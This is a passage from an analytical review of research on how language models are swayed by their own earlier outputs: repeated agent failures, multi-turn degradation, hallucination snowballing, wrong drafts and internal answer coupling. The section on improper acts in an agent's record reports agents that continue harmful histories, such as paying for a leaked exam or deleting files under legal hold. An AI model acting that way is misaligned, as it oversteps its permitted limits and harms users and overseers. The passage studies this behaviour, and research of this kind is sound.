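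| Benchmark | Task | Share of failures that resembled self-conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores in a text-based simulation | 48% |
| WebShop | Finding products on a simulated shopping site | 33% |
| GAIA | Questions that require web searches and other tools | 20% |

These estimates show that repeated mistakes are common among failures, but not that reading the first mistake caused the later ones. An agent that misunderstands a task would fail the same way again even if it couldn't see its first attempt. Nobody rewrote the histories to test this, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that which step was wrong is often a matter of opinion.

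The running sum avoids that difficulty but is much simpler than real work. Each turn has only one possible action and one right answer. A real agent chooses among many actions, may have several good plans and can often undo a mistake. The running sum's measure of success doesn't allow for undoing mistakes. Sinha and colleagues describe progress on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also expect that training a model on the task could change the results.

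In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) deleted all but the latest round of an agent's history whenever the history reached twelve rounds. Across eight simulated environments, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 54.4 to 68.9. In a maze, where an agent that repeats itself makes no progress, the score rose from 39 to 83.

Deleting rounds removes the agent's own words, but it also shortens the input and discards what the environment returned. Wan and colleagues blame imitation because, as the history grew, the model drew more heavily on its own earlier replies, while the weight it gave to the environment's messages stayed about level. This suggests imitation but does not isolate it as the cause. Deletion also lowered scores in some cases. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.0 on ALFWorld with its full history and 54.5 with the regular deletions.

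### Answering before the question is complete

In ordinary conversations, an early mistake often comes from answering too soon. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as writing code, solving word problems and summarizing documents, into small pieces. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one word problem, the user first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentioned that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes.

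In more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, scores averaged 39 percent lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when the model received it all at once. Models kept 95 percent of their original performance when they got all the pieces as a list in a single message, so the rewording does not explain the drop.

The models' consistency fell more than their ability. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times. The score near the top of each set of ten fell by 16 percent on average, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. One would expect this pattern if chance events early in a conversation decide how it ends, as the first draws do in a Pólya urn.

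In the coding and mathematics tasks, conversations scored lower when the model answered early. The average score was 30.9 when the model first offered a solution in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since models may answer early on different kinds of problem. Still, answering early should have helped, because it gave the model more attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

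A further experiment on four of the tasks gives better evidence that the earlier conversation does harm.

| What the model receives | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then a last message that restates them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces restated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

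In the third row, the last message contains everything in the first row's single message. If the earlier turns had no effect, the third-row score should be at least as high as the first-row score, since the model has already had other chances to answer. Instead, it is 18 points lower for GPT-4o-mini and 14 points lower for GPT-4o. The models' own wrong answers are an obvious possible cause, but the input is also longer and contains the user's scattered messages.

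The two reasoning models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance in these conversations as the other models. Their answers were also about a third longer, and Laban and Hayashi found that longer answers tend to contain more assumptions, which the model may later confuse with the user's requirements. The user always states the next step exactly in the running sum, but here the model has to notice when a new detail contradicts something it assumed earlier.

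In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to a gap between what the user intends and what the model understands, rather than to a weakness in the models' abilities. That gap may well explain the bad first guesses, but part of the drop remained after the user had spelled everything out.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used logs of real conversations in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, because real users don't usually give their instructions in fragments. They varied how much of the assistant's side they gave to four models, including GPT-5.2, and had another model judge the new replies. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave results as good as the full text, and sometimes better. Removing the replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality only modestly. One reason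 is that 36 percent of the later requests made sense without any history.

In one of their examples, a user asked for code to group data with one method, UMAP, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. When the model's earlier code was in the context, it copied over a UMAP setting and introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code when the earlier code was left out. In the main experiment, though, the earlier replies came from the logs and not from the models under test, so it measured the effect of any assistant's replies, not specifically a model's own.

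Throwing away every reply also loses the good ones. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) proposes a more selective method, Loci, which uses signs of failure to estimate which earlier turns were faulty and repairs only those.

### Speech models and their previous judgments

Some systems deliberately pass a model's last answer back to it. For instance, a model that tracks a speaker's emotion may receive speech in short chunks, each accompanied by the label it gave the previous chunk, such as "sad". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?*, tested how that label affects the model's next answer. They gave the model Qwen2-Audio 120 chunks of speech and paired each with all six possible previous labels in turn, leaving the sound unchanged.

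The model named the right emotion 72.5 percent of the time without a previous label and 30.4 percent of the time with one. When the inserted label was wrong, the model adopted it 71 percent of the time, ranging from 5 percent for one emotion to 98 percent for another. The researchers tried ten prompts, seven of which told the model not to use the previous label, and it adopted wrong labels at least 59 percent of the time with every prompt.

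A previous label can be useful evidence because emotions usually last longer than one chunk. A listener who has just heard someone sounding sad should lean towards "sad" if the next few words are unclear. On unclear chunks, a correct label raised the accuracy of three speech models by 17 to 41 percentage points. In the main test, however, five out of six inserted labels were wrong, far more than in a working system. The fall to 30.4 percent therefore shows how strongly a previous label influences predictions, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a deployed system would lose.

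The remedy is to judge each chunk without the label and bring in the past afterwards. Let q(y) be the probability of emotion y from the current chunk alone, p_old(y) its probability before the chunk, ρ the chance that the emotion has stayed the same, and K the number of emotions. In its basic form, the update is

p_new(y) ∝ q(y) × [ρ × p_old(y) + (1 − ρ) / (K − 1) × (1 − p_old(y))]

Suppose there are six emotions, ρ is 0.8, and the system is 90 percent sure that the speaker is sad. From the next chunk alone, it would put "angry" at 70 percent, "sad" at 10, and each of the other four at 5. The formula lowers "sad" to 59 percent and raises "angry" to 32. If the chunk after that gives the same estimates, "angry" reaches 76 percent. The old belief slows the change, but it can't affect the estimates made from each new chunk. Methods built on this update were the most accurate in all eight combinations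 of four speech models and two benchmarks.

### Improper acts in an agent's record

Past conduct matters more when an agent can delete files or make payments. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) uses 100 short scenarios in which the agent's record already contains three harmful acts. In one, the agent has asked for a leaked exam, paid for it and used it to plan its studies. The model then picks the next act from two safe options and two harmful ones. With a neutral instruction and no reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never picked a harmful option. When the prompt also included a one-sentence instruction to stay consistent with the strategy in the history, they picked a harmful option in 91 to 98 percent of scenarios.

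The added sentence was not enough by itself. When all three earlier acts were safe, no model chose a harmful act in more than 8 percent of scenarios. After one harmful act, Sonnet 4.6 chose another in 44 percent of scenarios, and after two, in 98 percent. GPT-5.5's rate stayed low after one harmful act but reached 76 percent after two. Harmful acts in the record clearly changed what these models did next, but only because the instruction told them to follow the record.

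The neutral instruction would better test whether a bad history leads an agent to choose harmful acts unprompted. Under that instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose harmful acts in 76 percent of scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48 percent. But Rodríguez Salgado didn't run it with a safe history, so it isn't clear how many of these choices the bad history caused.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, did use a matched comparison, and they didn't instruct the agent to be consistent. Their agent works through ten requests, for example to delete old files. The seventh file is under a legal hold, so the agent must not delete it. The third is either an ordinary file or one whose legal hold the legal department has lifted, so deleting it is correct in both cases.

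All 13 models tested committed the later violation more often when the third item was a file with a lifted hold, though the increase was very small in the least affected. Nemotron-3.5 deleted or otherwise released the restricted item in 5 percent of runs after an ordinary item and in 53 percent after the look-alike file with the lifted hold. For Qwen3.5-9B, the count rose from 1 to 45 of 192 runs.

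To check that the agent's own action mattered, Tian and colleagues edited the record to show the agent needlessly skipping the look-alike. The models then became more likely to skip the restricted item as well. The same edit to an ordinary item had only about a fifth of the effect. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87 percent of the original effect in every model tested, even though the models could already work out the status from the record.

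The history contained no mistakes before the violation, only a decision that spread, so a search for errors would have found nothing to delete. Reasoning reduced the problem but did not remove it. Over ten separate attempts, the look-alike raised Nemotron-3.5's chance of at least one violation from 18 to 75 percent without reasoning, and from 15 to 42 percent with it.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some frontier models can recognize inserted turns as not their own. Experiments with planted records may therefore not show how models react to a record of things they really did. No published study seems to have compared the later conduct of agents that committed an improper act themselves with that of matched agents that had behaved properly, without telling either group to stay consistent.

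## Wrong steps and rejected drafts in reasoning

One mistake can also lead to another within a single answer. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration with ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. (That product is 9,685.) In a separate conversation, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9,677. The researchers call this a snowballed hallucination, a false claim that a model makes to support an earlier wrong answer but rejects when asked about it alone.

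The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. One set asked whether a number was prime, and it always was. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. Each question in the third set listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asked whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. A model could therefore justify a wrong answer only with a specific false claim, such as a pair of factors, a senator's name or a flight that didn't exist. The researchers then presented that claim to the same model in a new conversation.

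| Model | Wrong answers | False supporting claims the model rejected when asked separately | Wrong answers when told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 60% | 67% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 87% | 4% |

Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95 percent of the time. Testing whether a number is prime takes more steps than a transformer can carry out before its first token, so that first word was often little better than a guess. When the models were told to think step by step, they worked through the problem before answering, and most of the errors disappeared. GPT-4 still gave 58 wrong answers out of 1,500, and 55 of them involved a false claim that it could identify as false.

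The check on prime numbers used only false factors, so a model that tended to answer "no" would have scored well regardless of the number.

Zhang and colleagues attribute snowballing to exposure bias, but continuation explains it at least as well. Almost everyone who writes that a number is not prime goes on to give a factor, so a good predictor of text will do the same. Self-delusion could also contribute. A person who writes "No" has usually done the calculation, but a model that can't do it in one step doesn't have the result. If the model treats its own "No" as if that person had written it, the "No" counts as strong evidence of a factor. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

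### What later models do

Some newer models still rarely take back a wrong answer. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on requests such as naming a politician born in New York City. From each model's wrong answers, they kept those the model could identify as wrong when questioned separately. They then put each answer back at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. The models retracted between 2 and 26 percent of these answers.

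To find the reason, Yang and Jia then used unrelated questions to fit a linear formula for estimating, from a model's internal activity, whether the model represents a statement as true. On the models' own answers, the formula was poor at separating right from wrong but good at predicting which answers the models would retract. When they pushed the activity towards "false" at the last token of the answer, the models retracted more than 70 percent of all their answers, including correct ones. Pushing it towards "true" almost eliminated retractions.

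So the models seem to represent these wrong answers as true just after writing them. That looks more like a false belief than like a model continuing from an answer it represents as false. But the experiment doesn't show that writing the answer created the belief, because the model may have favoured that answer before writing it.

Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which they note often retract what they have written. But more reasoning does not always help with facts a model doesn't know. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes how OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b suggested a year for an award and then invented details to support it. On a set of short factual questions, wrong final answers first appeared 46 percent of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17 percent at high effort. High-effort reasoning is longer, so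 the wrong answer didn't necessarily appear after fewer words, but a larger share of the reasoning followed it.

Snowballing also occurs in long factual answers. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, compared Qwen3 models of different sizes and found that one unsupported claim made the next more likely, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. But the larger model had a lower error rate in both cases. After a supported claim, its next claim was unsupported 29 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for the smallest model. After an unsupported claim, the rates were about 50 and about 80 percent. These rates don't support Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. The smallest model's ratio could not have exceeded 1.35, because at that ratio every claim after an unsupported one would also be unsupported.

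Chakrabarti also found that unsupported claims become more common towards the end of an answer. On one benchmark, their estimated rate rose from 11 to 28 percent for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A perfect predictor's average error rate would stay level, so the models must be adding errors of their own, unless they state the best-known facts first.

### Changing one step

To find out whether a wrong step causes a wrong answer, researchers can insert one themselves. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, started with problems that Google's Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly in several steps. They changed one step, for instance by altering a number or ruling out the right option, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. There were three possible outcomes:

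- Bypass: the model ignores the wrong step and reaches the right answer.
- Correction: the model points out the mistake and reaches the right answer.
- Propagation: the model follows the wrong step to a wrong answer.

They first sorted 21,238 continuations by searching for words such as "wait", the original values and wrong answers. This simple rule often failed, so they used another language model to judge the cases.

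| Continuations | Accuracy on unaltered problems | Bypass | Correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, sorted by the rule | – | 38.7% | 18.3% | 43.0% |
| All, sorted with the judge | – | 45.3% | 26.9% | 27.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

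The last three rows also use the judge, whose split between bypass and correction is unreliable. When Jia and Mu varied the judge's instructions, the share of non-propagating continuations it labeled bypass ranged from 4 to 89 percent. Propagation is a more reliable measure. Two human annotators agreed about it in all 500 cases they checked, but they found that the study overcounted it on the hard reasoning problems. In a random sample, they put propagation at 24 percent on those problems, 15 percent on general knowledge, and zero on school mathematics, so the ranking is the same but the differences are smaller.

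Difficulty affected how often a change led to a wrong answer much more than the kind of change did. Altered numbers led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of continuations on school mathematics and 64.5 percent on a harder set of arithmetic problems. In the general-knowledge test, where the format is always the same, propagation ranged from 7.5 percent in high-school psychology to 53.7 percent in a subject called global facts.

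This makes sense if the question and the text already written both influence the model's answer. An easy question points strongly to the right answer, so one wrong step makes little difference, but a hard question gives weaker guidance, so the step has more influence. Some of the pattern may be ordinary failure, because a model that gets 58 percent of problems right may also have gone wrong without the altered step. But the continuations that ended in a wrong answer reused the words of the altered step more often than those that bypassed it, which suggests that the step caused some of the errors.

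The same test on a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, produced propagation rates of only 3 to 17 percent, even though the model was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets of problems. The altered step was in the solution the model writes after its thinking, not in the thinking itself. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that inserted errors clearly lowered the accuracy of every model tested except the full DeepSeek-R1. But on one mathematics benchmark, two large models without reasoning training, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B, recovered about as often as the reasoning model QwQ. Reasoning training seems to strengthen an ability that large models already have.

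### Drafts that contain mistakes

Developers often give a model a finished attempt and ask for a better one. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested what happens when the attempt is wrong. They gave 11 reasoning models problems from eight sets: four mathematics competitions, science questions, general knowledge, code, and the number puzzle Game of 24. Each model attempted the problems without help, then with one or two wrong drafts in the prompt. The instructions were to check each draft step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then write a correct solution.

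Accuracy usually fell by 10 to 20 percentage points on the competition problems, and by more on some other tasks. The researchers call this effect contextual drag. The table shows accuracy in percent on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and the Game of 24. The researchers tested the proprietary models only on the mathematics competitions.

| Model | AIME, no draft | AIME, one wrong draft | AIME, two wrong drafts | Game of 24, no draft | Game of 24, one wrong draft | Game of 24, two wrong drafts |
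|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 | – | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 51.0 | 79.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.7 | 20.2 | 11.1 | 76.3 | 32.9 | 23.3 |

The evidence for drag in the proprietary models is weak. Averaged over the four competitions, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's score by about 3 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by about 2, compared with 33 for gpt-oss-20b. The AIME figures come from 13 problems with 16 attempts each, so GPT-5's drop on AIME is 12 answers out of 208. The published AIME figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro are identical in all three conditions, which may be a copying error.

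For each task, the drafts came from the three open-weight models that did best on it, so some of the tested models read drafts they had written and others never did. Gpt-oss-20b wrote none of the drafts and was among the worst affected, so contextual drag doesn't depend on a model reading its own work. The experiment can't show whether authorship makes the effect stronger.

Cheng and colleagues also chose the problems for their difficulty, keeping a problem only if the models that wrote the drafts had given at least two right and two wrong answers to it. This left 569 of 2,629 general-knowledge questions. Jia and Mu found that a wrong step does the most harm on problems like these, so the average loss over a whole benchmark would probably be smaller.

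Following a draft can also be sensible. Suppose a strong model's drafts are right 80 percent of the time and the reader alone would be right 60 percent. A reader who always copied the draft would gain 20 percentage points in ordinary use but get every answer wrong in a test that used only wrong drafts. When the researchers supplied correct drafts, accuracy generally rose a lot, so the longer prompt was not the main cause of the drop seen with wrong drafts.

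### How close the new answer stays to the old one

In the Game of 24, a player combines four whole numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24, using each number once. Every solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations where branches meet. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other, where each change adds, removes or replaces one number or operation.

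Suppose the task is to make 24 from 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the wrong draft is (1 + 2 + 4) × 3, which equals 21. The correct solution (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 is two changes away, because the 3 and the 4 swap places. The correct solution 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 is four changes away, because both plus signs also become multiplication signs. If a model tends to answer 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 without a draft but (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 after reading this one, it has kept the draft's structure.

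The models' solutions were closer to the wrong draft when the models had read it than when they had not. The gap remained when the researchers removed a line that allowed models to reuse sound ideas from the draft. As the example shows, the solution closer to the draft is sometimes the right one. But the gap, together with the fall in accuracy, suggests that the models were reworking the draft when they needed a different approach.

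Other researchers have found the same tendency in programming and in multiple-choice tests. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested small code models on programs they had already failed to write correctly. When the failed program was in the model's input, between 33 and 68 percent of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2 to 14 percent when the model started over. Starting over also succeeded more often. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models took a science test, and more than 75 percent of their wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the conversation. The share would have been about a third if one of the three wrong options had been mentioned and the models' errors were spread evenly.

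A model may repeat an action even after seeing clear evidence that it failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small agents that had just seen a command to a software tool fail. The failed command had not been the agent's most likely next action on any test item beforehand, but it became the most likely on a large fraction of them.

### Repeated refinement

If a model revises its own answer many times, the result depends on two rates. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) calls them the fix rate, f, which is the chance that a revision corrects a wrong answer, and the break rate, b, which is the chance that it spoils a right one. If the accuracy before a revision is a, the accuracy afterwards is

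a × (1 − b) + (1 − a) × f

If the fix rate f (the share of wrong answers that a revision corrects) and the break rate b (the share of right answers that it makes wrong) stay the same, repeated revision moves accuracy toward f / (f + b), wherever it started. With a fix rate of 10 percent and a break rate of 20 percent, a model that starts at 60 percent accuracy falls to 52 percent after one revision and eventually to 33 percent. If the break rate were 5 percent, its accuracy would eventually rise to 67 percent. Contextual drag lowers the fix rate, because the new attempt tends to repeat the old mistake.

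Cheng and colleagues saw such a decline in gpt-oss-20b. The model answered once without help, then repeatedly revised its latest answer, whether or not that answer was right. Its accuracy gradually fell. When they had the model answer several times independently and took the most common answer, accuracy rose steadily. If each independent attempt is right 60 percent of the time, at least three out of five will be right 68 percent of the time. Revisions don't provide this benefit, because each one depends on the last.

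The researchers chose gpt-oss-20b for this test because drag affected it so strongly, so the result doesn't mean refinement harms every model. *Beyond Self-Consistency* still recommends building on earlier attempts, because even failed attempts often contain correct steps. It suggests showing the model the full previous solution, described neutrally as "a previous attempt", without asking for corrections.

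### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

A model might follow a wrong draft because it does not detect the mistake. To test this, Cheng and colleagues repeatedly stated in the prompt that the draft's final answer was incorrect and must not be copied. This label helped some models a lot. On a 2025 competition run by Harvard and MIT students (HMMT), Nemotron-32B scored 80 percent without a draft, 65 with an unlabelled wrong draft and 77 with a labelled one. But on the AIME, adding the label left gpt-oss-20b's score almost unchanged, at 18 percent compared with 19, and lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 55 to 34.

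On the general-knowledge questions, most models did better with a wrong draft labelled as wrong than with no draft. The researchers suggest that this is because these questions depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the label rules out one of the four options, which raises the accuracy of blind guessing from 25 to 33 percent. On the science questions, which are also multiple-choice, accuracy still fell, so the harm from seeing the wrong draft must have outweighed this benefit.

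An unlabelled draft from a strong model is evidence about the answer, so a model can reasonably rely on it. In this experiment, the prompt says that the draft's answer is wrong, so the model has no reason to trust that answer. It may still be right to reuse some of the steps, since a solution can contain good work and reach a wrong answer. If the model's accuracy falls below its accuracy without a draft, it reused the wrong parts or was misled in some other way.

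The researchers also looked at runs in which the model had declared an unlabelled draft incorrect. In these runs, Nemotron-7B scored 83 percent on the AIME, compared with 68 percent without a draft, while gpt-oss-20b scored 34 percent on the HMMT, compared with 57 percent without a draft. Selecting runs in which the model recognised that the draft was wrong favours runs that were going well. This could explain some of Nemotron's gain, but gpt-oss-20b did much worse than usual even in these better runs.

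### Two partial remedies

One remedy is to clean up the draft before the model uses it. In one version, the model rewrites the draft and then solves the problem with the rewritten draft in its prompt. In the other, it plans a strategy without the draft in its prompt, keeps only the draft steps that fit the plan, and uses them to solve the problem. Neither final prompt includes an instruction to check the draft, so the fair comparison is with a prompt that has the original draft and no such instruction.

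| Model and task | No draft | Untreated wrong draft | Rewritten draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HMMT 2025 | 58.6 | 42.3 | 62.2 | 45.8 |
| Nemotron-32B, HMMT 2025 | 80.4 | 67.6 | 74.4 | 92.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, science questions | 58.2 | 38.2 | 46.9 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, science questions | 57.6 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 58.4 |

Filtering was the more consistent of the two methods, probably because the plan comes from a fresh start, whereas the draft can mislead the model again during rewriting. Both methods at least double the computation, which could itself raise scores, so scores above the "no draft" column don't prove that a filtered draft is better than none.

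The other remedy is further training. Cheng and colleagues built examples in which gpt-oss-20b judges a draft to be wrong and then solves the problem as though it had never seen the draft. They mixed these with examples in which the model approves a correct draft and reuses its answer. With one wrong draft in the prompt, training raised accuracy from 17.5 to 40.6 percent on the 2024 AIME, still below the 51.9 percent without a draft, and from only 18.8 to 20.7 percent on the 2025 AIME. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports a milder form of this problem after training that starts from failed reasoning.

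### Why thinking helped with the running sum

These results seem to contradict Sinha and colleagues, who found that wrong totals in the history did not affect Qwen3 models when they were allowed to think. Cheng and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models in thinking mode, but a wrong draft made them perform much worse. The difference in results must therefore come mainly from the tasks or the prompts.

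One possible explanation for the difference is how much the models attend to the earlier work. In the running sum, their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, whereas the prompt for contextual drag included an instruction to go through the draft step by step. Cheng and colleagues tried removing that instruction, which should restore the lost accuracy if the instruction were the whole cause.

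| Model and task | No draft | Wrong draft, told to check it | Wrong draft, not told to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 49.7 | 36.9 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, science questions | 57.6 | 34.2 | 22.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, HMMT 2025 | 58.6 | 20.5 | 42.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b, science questions | 47.0 | 16.9 | 26.7 |

Without the instruction to check the draft, gpt-oss-20b recovered part of its accuracy, but Qwen3-32B did worse on the science questions, and every score stayed well below the score without a draft. The shorter prompt still presented the draft as something to consider and included instructions for what to do if it was right or wrong, so the models could hardly ignore it. Attention to the draft may therefore still matter, but the instruction to check it explains only part of the drag.

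*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) places a wrong first step inside the model's own thinking, as if the model had just written it, without any such request. The largest Qwen3 model lost no accuracy, but most of the reasoning models tested lost between 3.7 and 11.4 percentage points, so thinking does not reliably protect a model from errors in the text it is continuing.

A wrong draft also differs in kind from an old total in the running sum, because it answers the question the model is working on and offers a method and a result that the model can adopt. The old totals answer earlier questions, and a model that adds up all the words again doesn't need them. They also come without any working, so there are no faulty steps to copy. They can mislead a model only if it starts the next sum from them or takes them as a sign that the writer is careless.

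Difficulty probably matters as well. A thinking model can easily add a short list of numbers correctly, whatever the history contains. Cheng and colleagues picked problems that strong models sometimes get wrong, where a model is less able to reject a plausible mistake. A direct test would put a wrong solution to a hard problem into the history as an earlier answer, ask the same question again without mentioning that answer, and compare the result with that of the same test on an easy sum.

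## Whether models treat their own words differently from other text

On the causal account, a model should use its own words as context for what follows but not as evidence about hidden facts. To do that, it has to distinguish its own words from other text and treat its guesses as adding no information beyond what the prompt provided.

The example of the two possible authors shows how this would work. Suppose the text contains the name "Maxwell". The model gives a probability s that an informed writer put it there, and 1 − s that it drew the name itself. Both sources produce "Maxwell" 30 percent of the time, so the name doesn't reveal where it came from. The chance that Maxwell wrote the paper is then

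s × 0.75 + (1 − s) × 0.25

A model that assumes an informed writer wrote every word has s = 1 and arrives at 75 percent. A model that assigns 90 percent probability to having drawn the name itself arrives at 30 percent, close to the correct 25. Ordinary conditioning is enough for this, without the do-operator, if the model also accounts for who wrote each word, because a blind guess is equally likely whoever the real author is.

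Pretraining gives a model little chance to learn to treat its own words differently from other text, because people wrote nearly all of the pretraining data. The model could learn this in post-training, which teaches it to write only one speaker's turns in chat transcripts that mark where each speaker's turn begins.

### How one answer shifts the next

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to another. The test covers 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, with six yes-or-no questions about each, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Pairing the questions in both orders gives 30 pairs per topic and 3,600 in all. Armstrong ran them on 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and instructed each model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey.

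The model didn't choose its first answer. Armstrong put either "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn, asked the second question and read off the log-odds of a "Yes":

ℓ = ln [P(Yes) / P(No)]

The coupling of the two questions is the difference that the first answer makes:

κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | first answer Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | first answer No)

A coupling of zero means the first answer has no influence on the second, and a positive coupling means it shifts the second answer in the same direction. The two conversations differ in a single token, so that token must cause the whole difference.

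On average, switching the first answer changed the probability of a second "Yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. Log-odds can make a small change look large, so a move from 99 to 99.9 percent is a coupling of 2.3, while a move from 50 to 60 percent is only 0.4. In two thirds of the pairs tested on instruction-tuned models, the model assigned at least 99 percent probability to its second answer when asked that question alone. Much of the measured coupling therefore comes from answers that were unlikely to change.

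The influence could also be positive or negative. The share of pairs with a positive coupling ranged from 12 to 100 percent, depending on the model. A negative coupling can be consistent, since someone who calls chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby.

### A direction inside the model

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. Armstrong compared these lists at the first answer:

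d_q(l) = h_l(Yes; q) − h_l(No; q)

Here h_l is the list after layer l, at the token that answers question q. Armstrong calls the difference, d_q, the commitment direction of that question. It depends only on the conversation up to the first answer, so the second question can't affect it.

One might expect a "Yes" to one question to make a "Yes" to another more likely if the two answers leave similar traces inside the model. Armstrong measured the similarity of two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point opposite ways. On subjects not used to choose the layer, the rank correlation between this similarity and the coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models, and it tended to be higher in larger ones.

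Some of this could arise because similar questions have similar answers. After Armstrong controlled for the similarity of the questions' wording and of the model's state before answering, the correlation was still between 0.27 and 0.68. It was also weaker where the second answer was most open to change. Among instruction-tuned models, it averaged 0.53 when the model was less than 90 percent sure of that answer and 0.75 when the model was at least 99 percent sure.

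To test whether the direction causes the coupling, Armstrong averaged the directions of many questions into one shared direction, g, scaled to length 1, and removed it:

h ← h − [(h · g) − m] × g

The product h · g is how far the token's list extends along g, and m is the typical value of that product in ordinary text. The edit gives every token the same value along g, so the model can no longer use that value to tell a "Yes" from a "No". Armstrong made this edit at every token, across the layers where later tokens pick up the first answer. The edit left at most 17 percent of the coupling in every model, even when Armstrong sorted the pairs by the model's confidence. Removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models left at least 75 percent.

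This is good evidence that the coupling depends on g, but not that g stores only a commitment to an earlier answer. The edit also changes the tokens of the second question, so it may interfere with how the model forms any yes-or-no answer. When Armstrong edited only the first answer, at a single layer, between 16 and 88 percent of the coupling remained in the instruction-tuned models. By that layer, some of the information had already spread to later tokens.

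### Scale, tuning and the system prompt

The models differ more in how they use the direction than in whether they have one. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the base models and the three smallest instruction-tuned models, the ten most important heads carried the whole coupling. In the models with 70 billion parameters or more, they carried 28 to 40 percent of it, so the influence of an answer is spread more widely.

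Instruction tuning often reversed the influence. Armstrong measured this by pushing the model's internal state a fixed distance along g, towards "Yes", and recording which way the second answer moved. The test included instruction-tuned versions of three base models.

| Model | Average change in the probability of a second "Yes" | Pairs with positive coupling | Questions that the push moved towards "No" |
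|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 9 points | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tuned | 9 points | 44% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 15 points | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 9 points | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 7 points | 74% | 0% |
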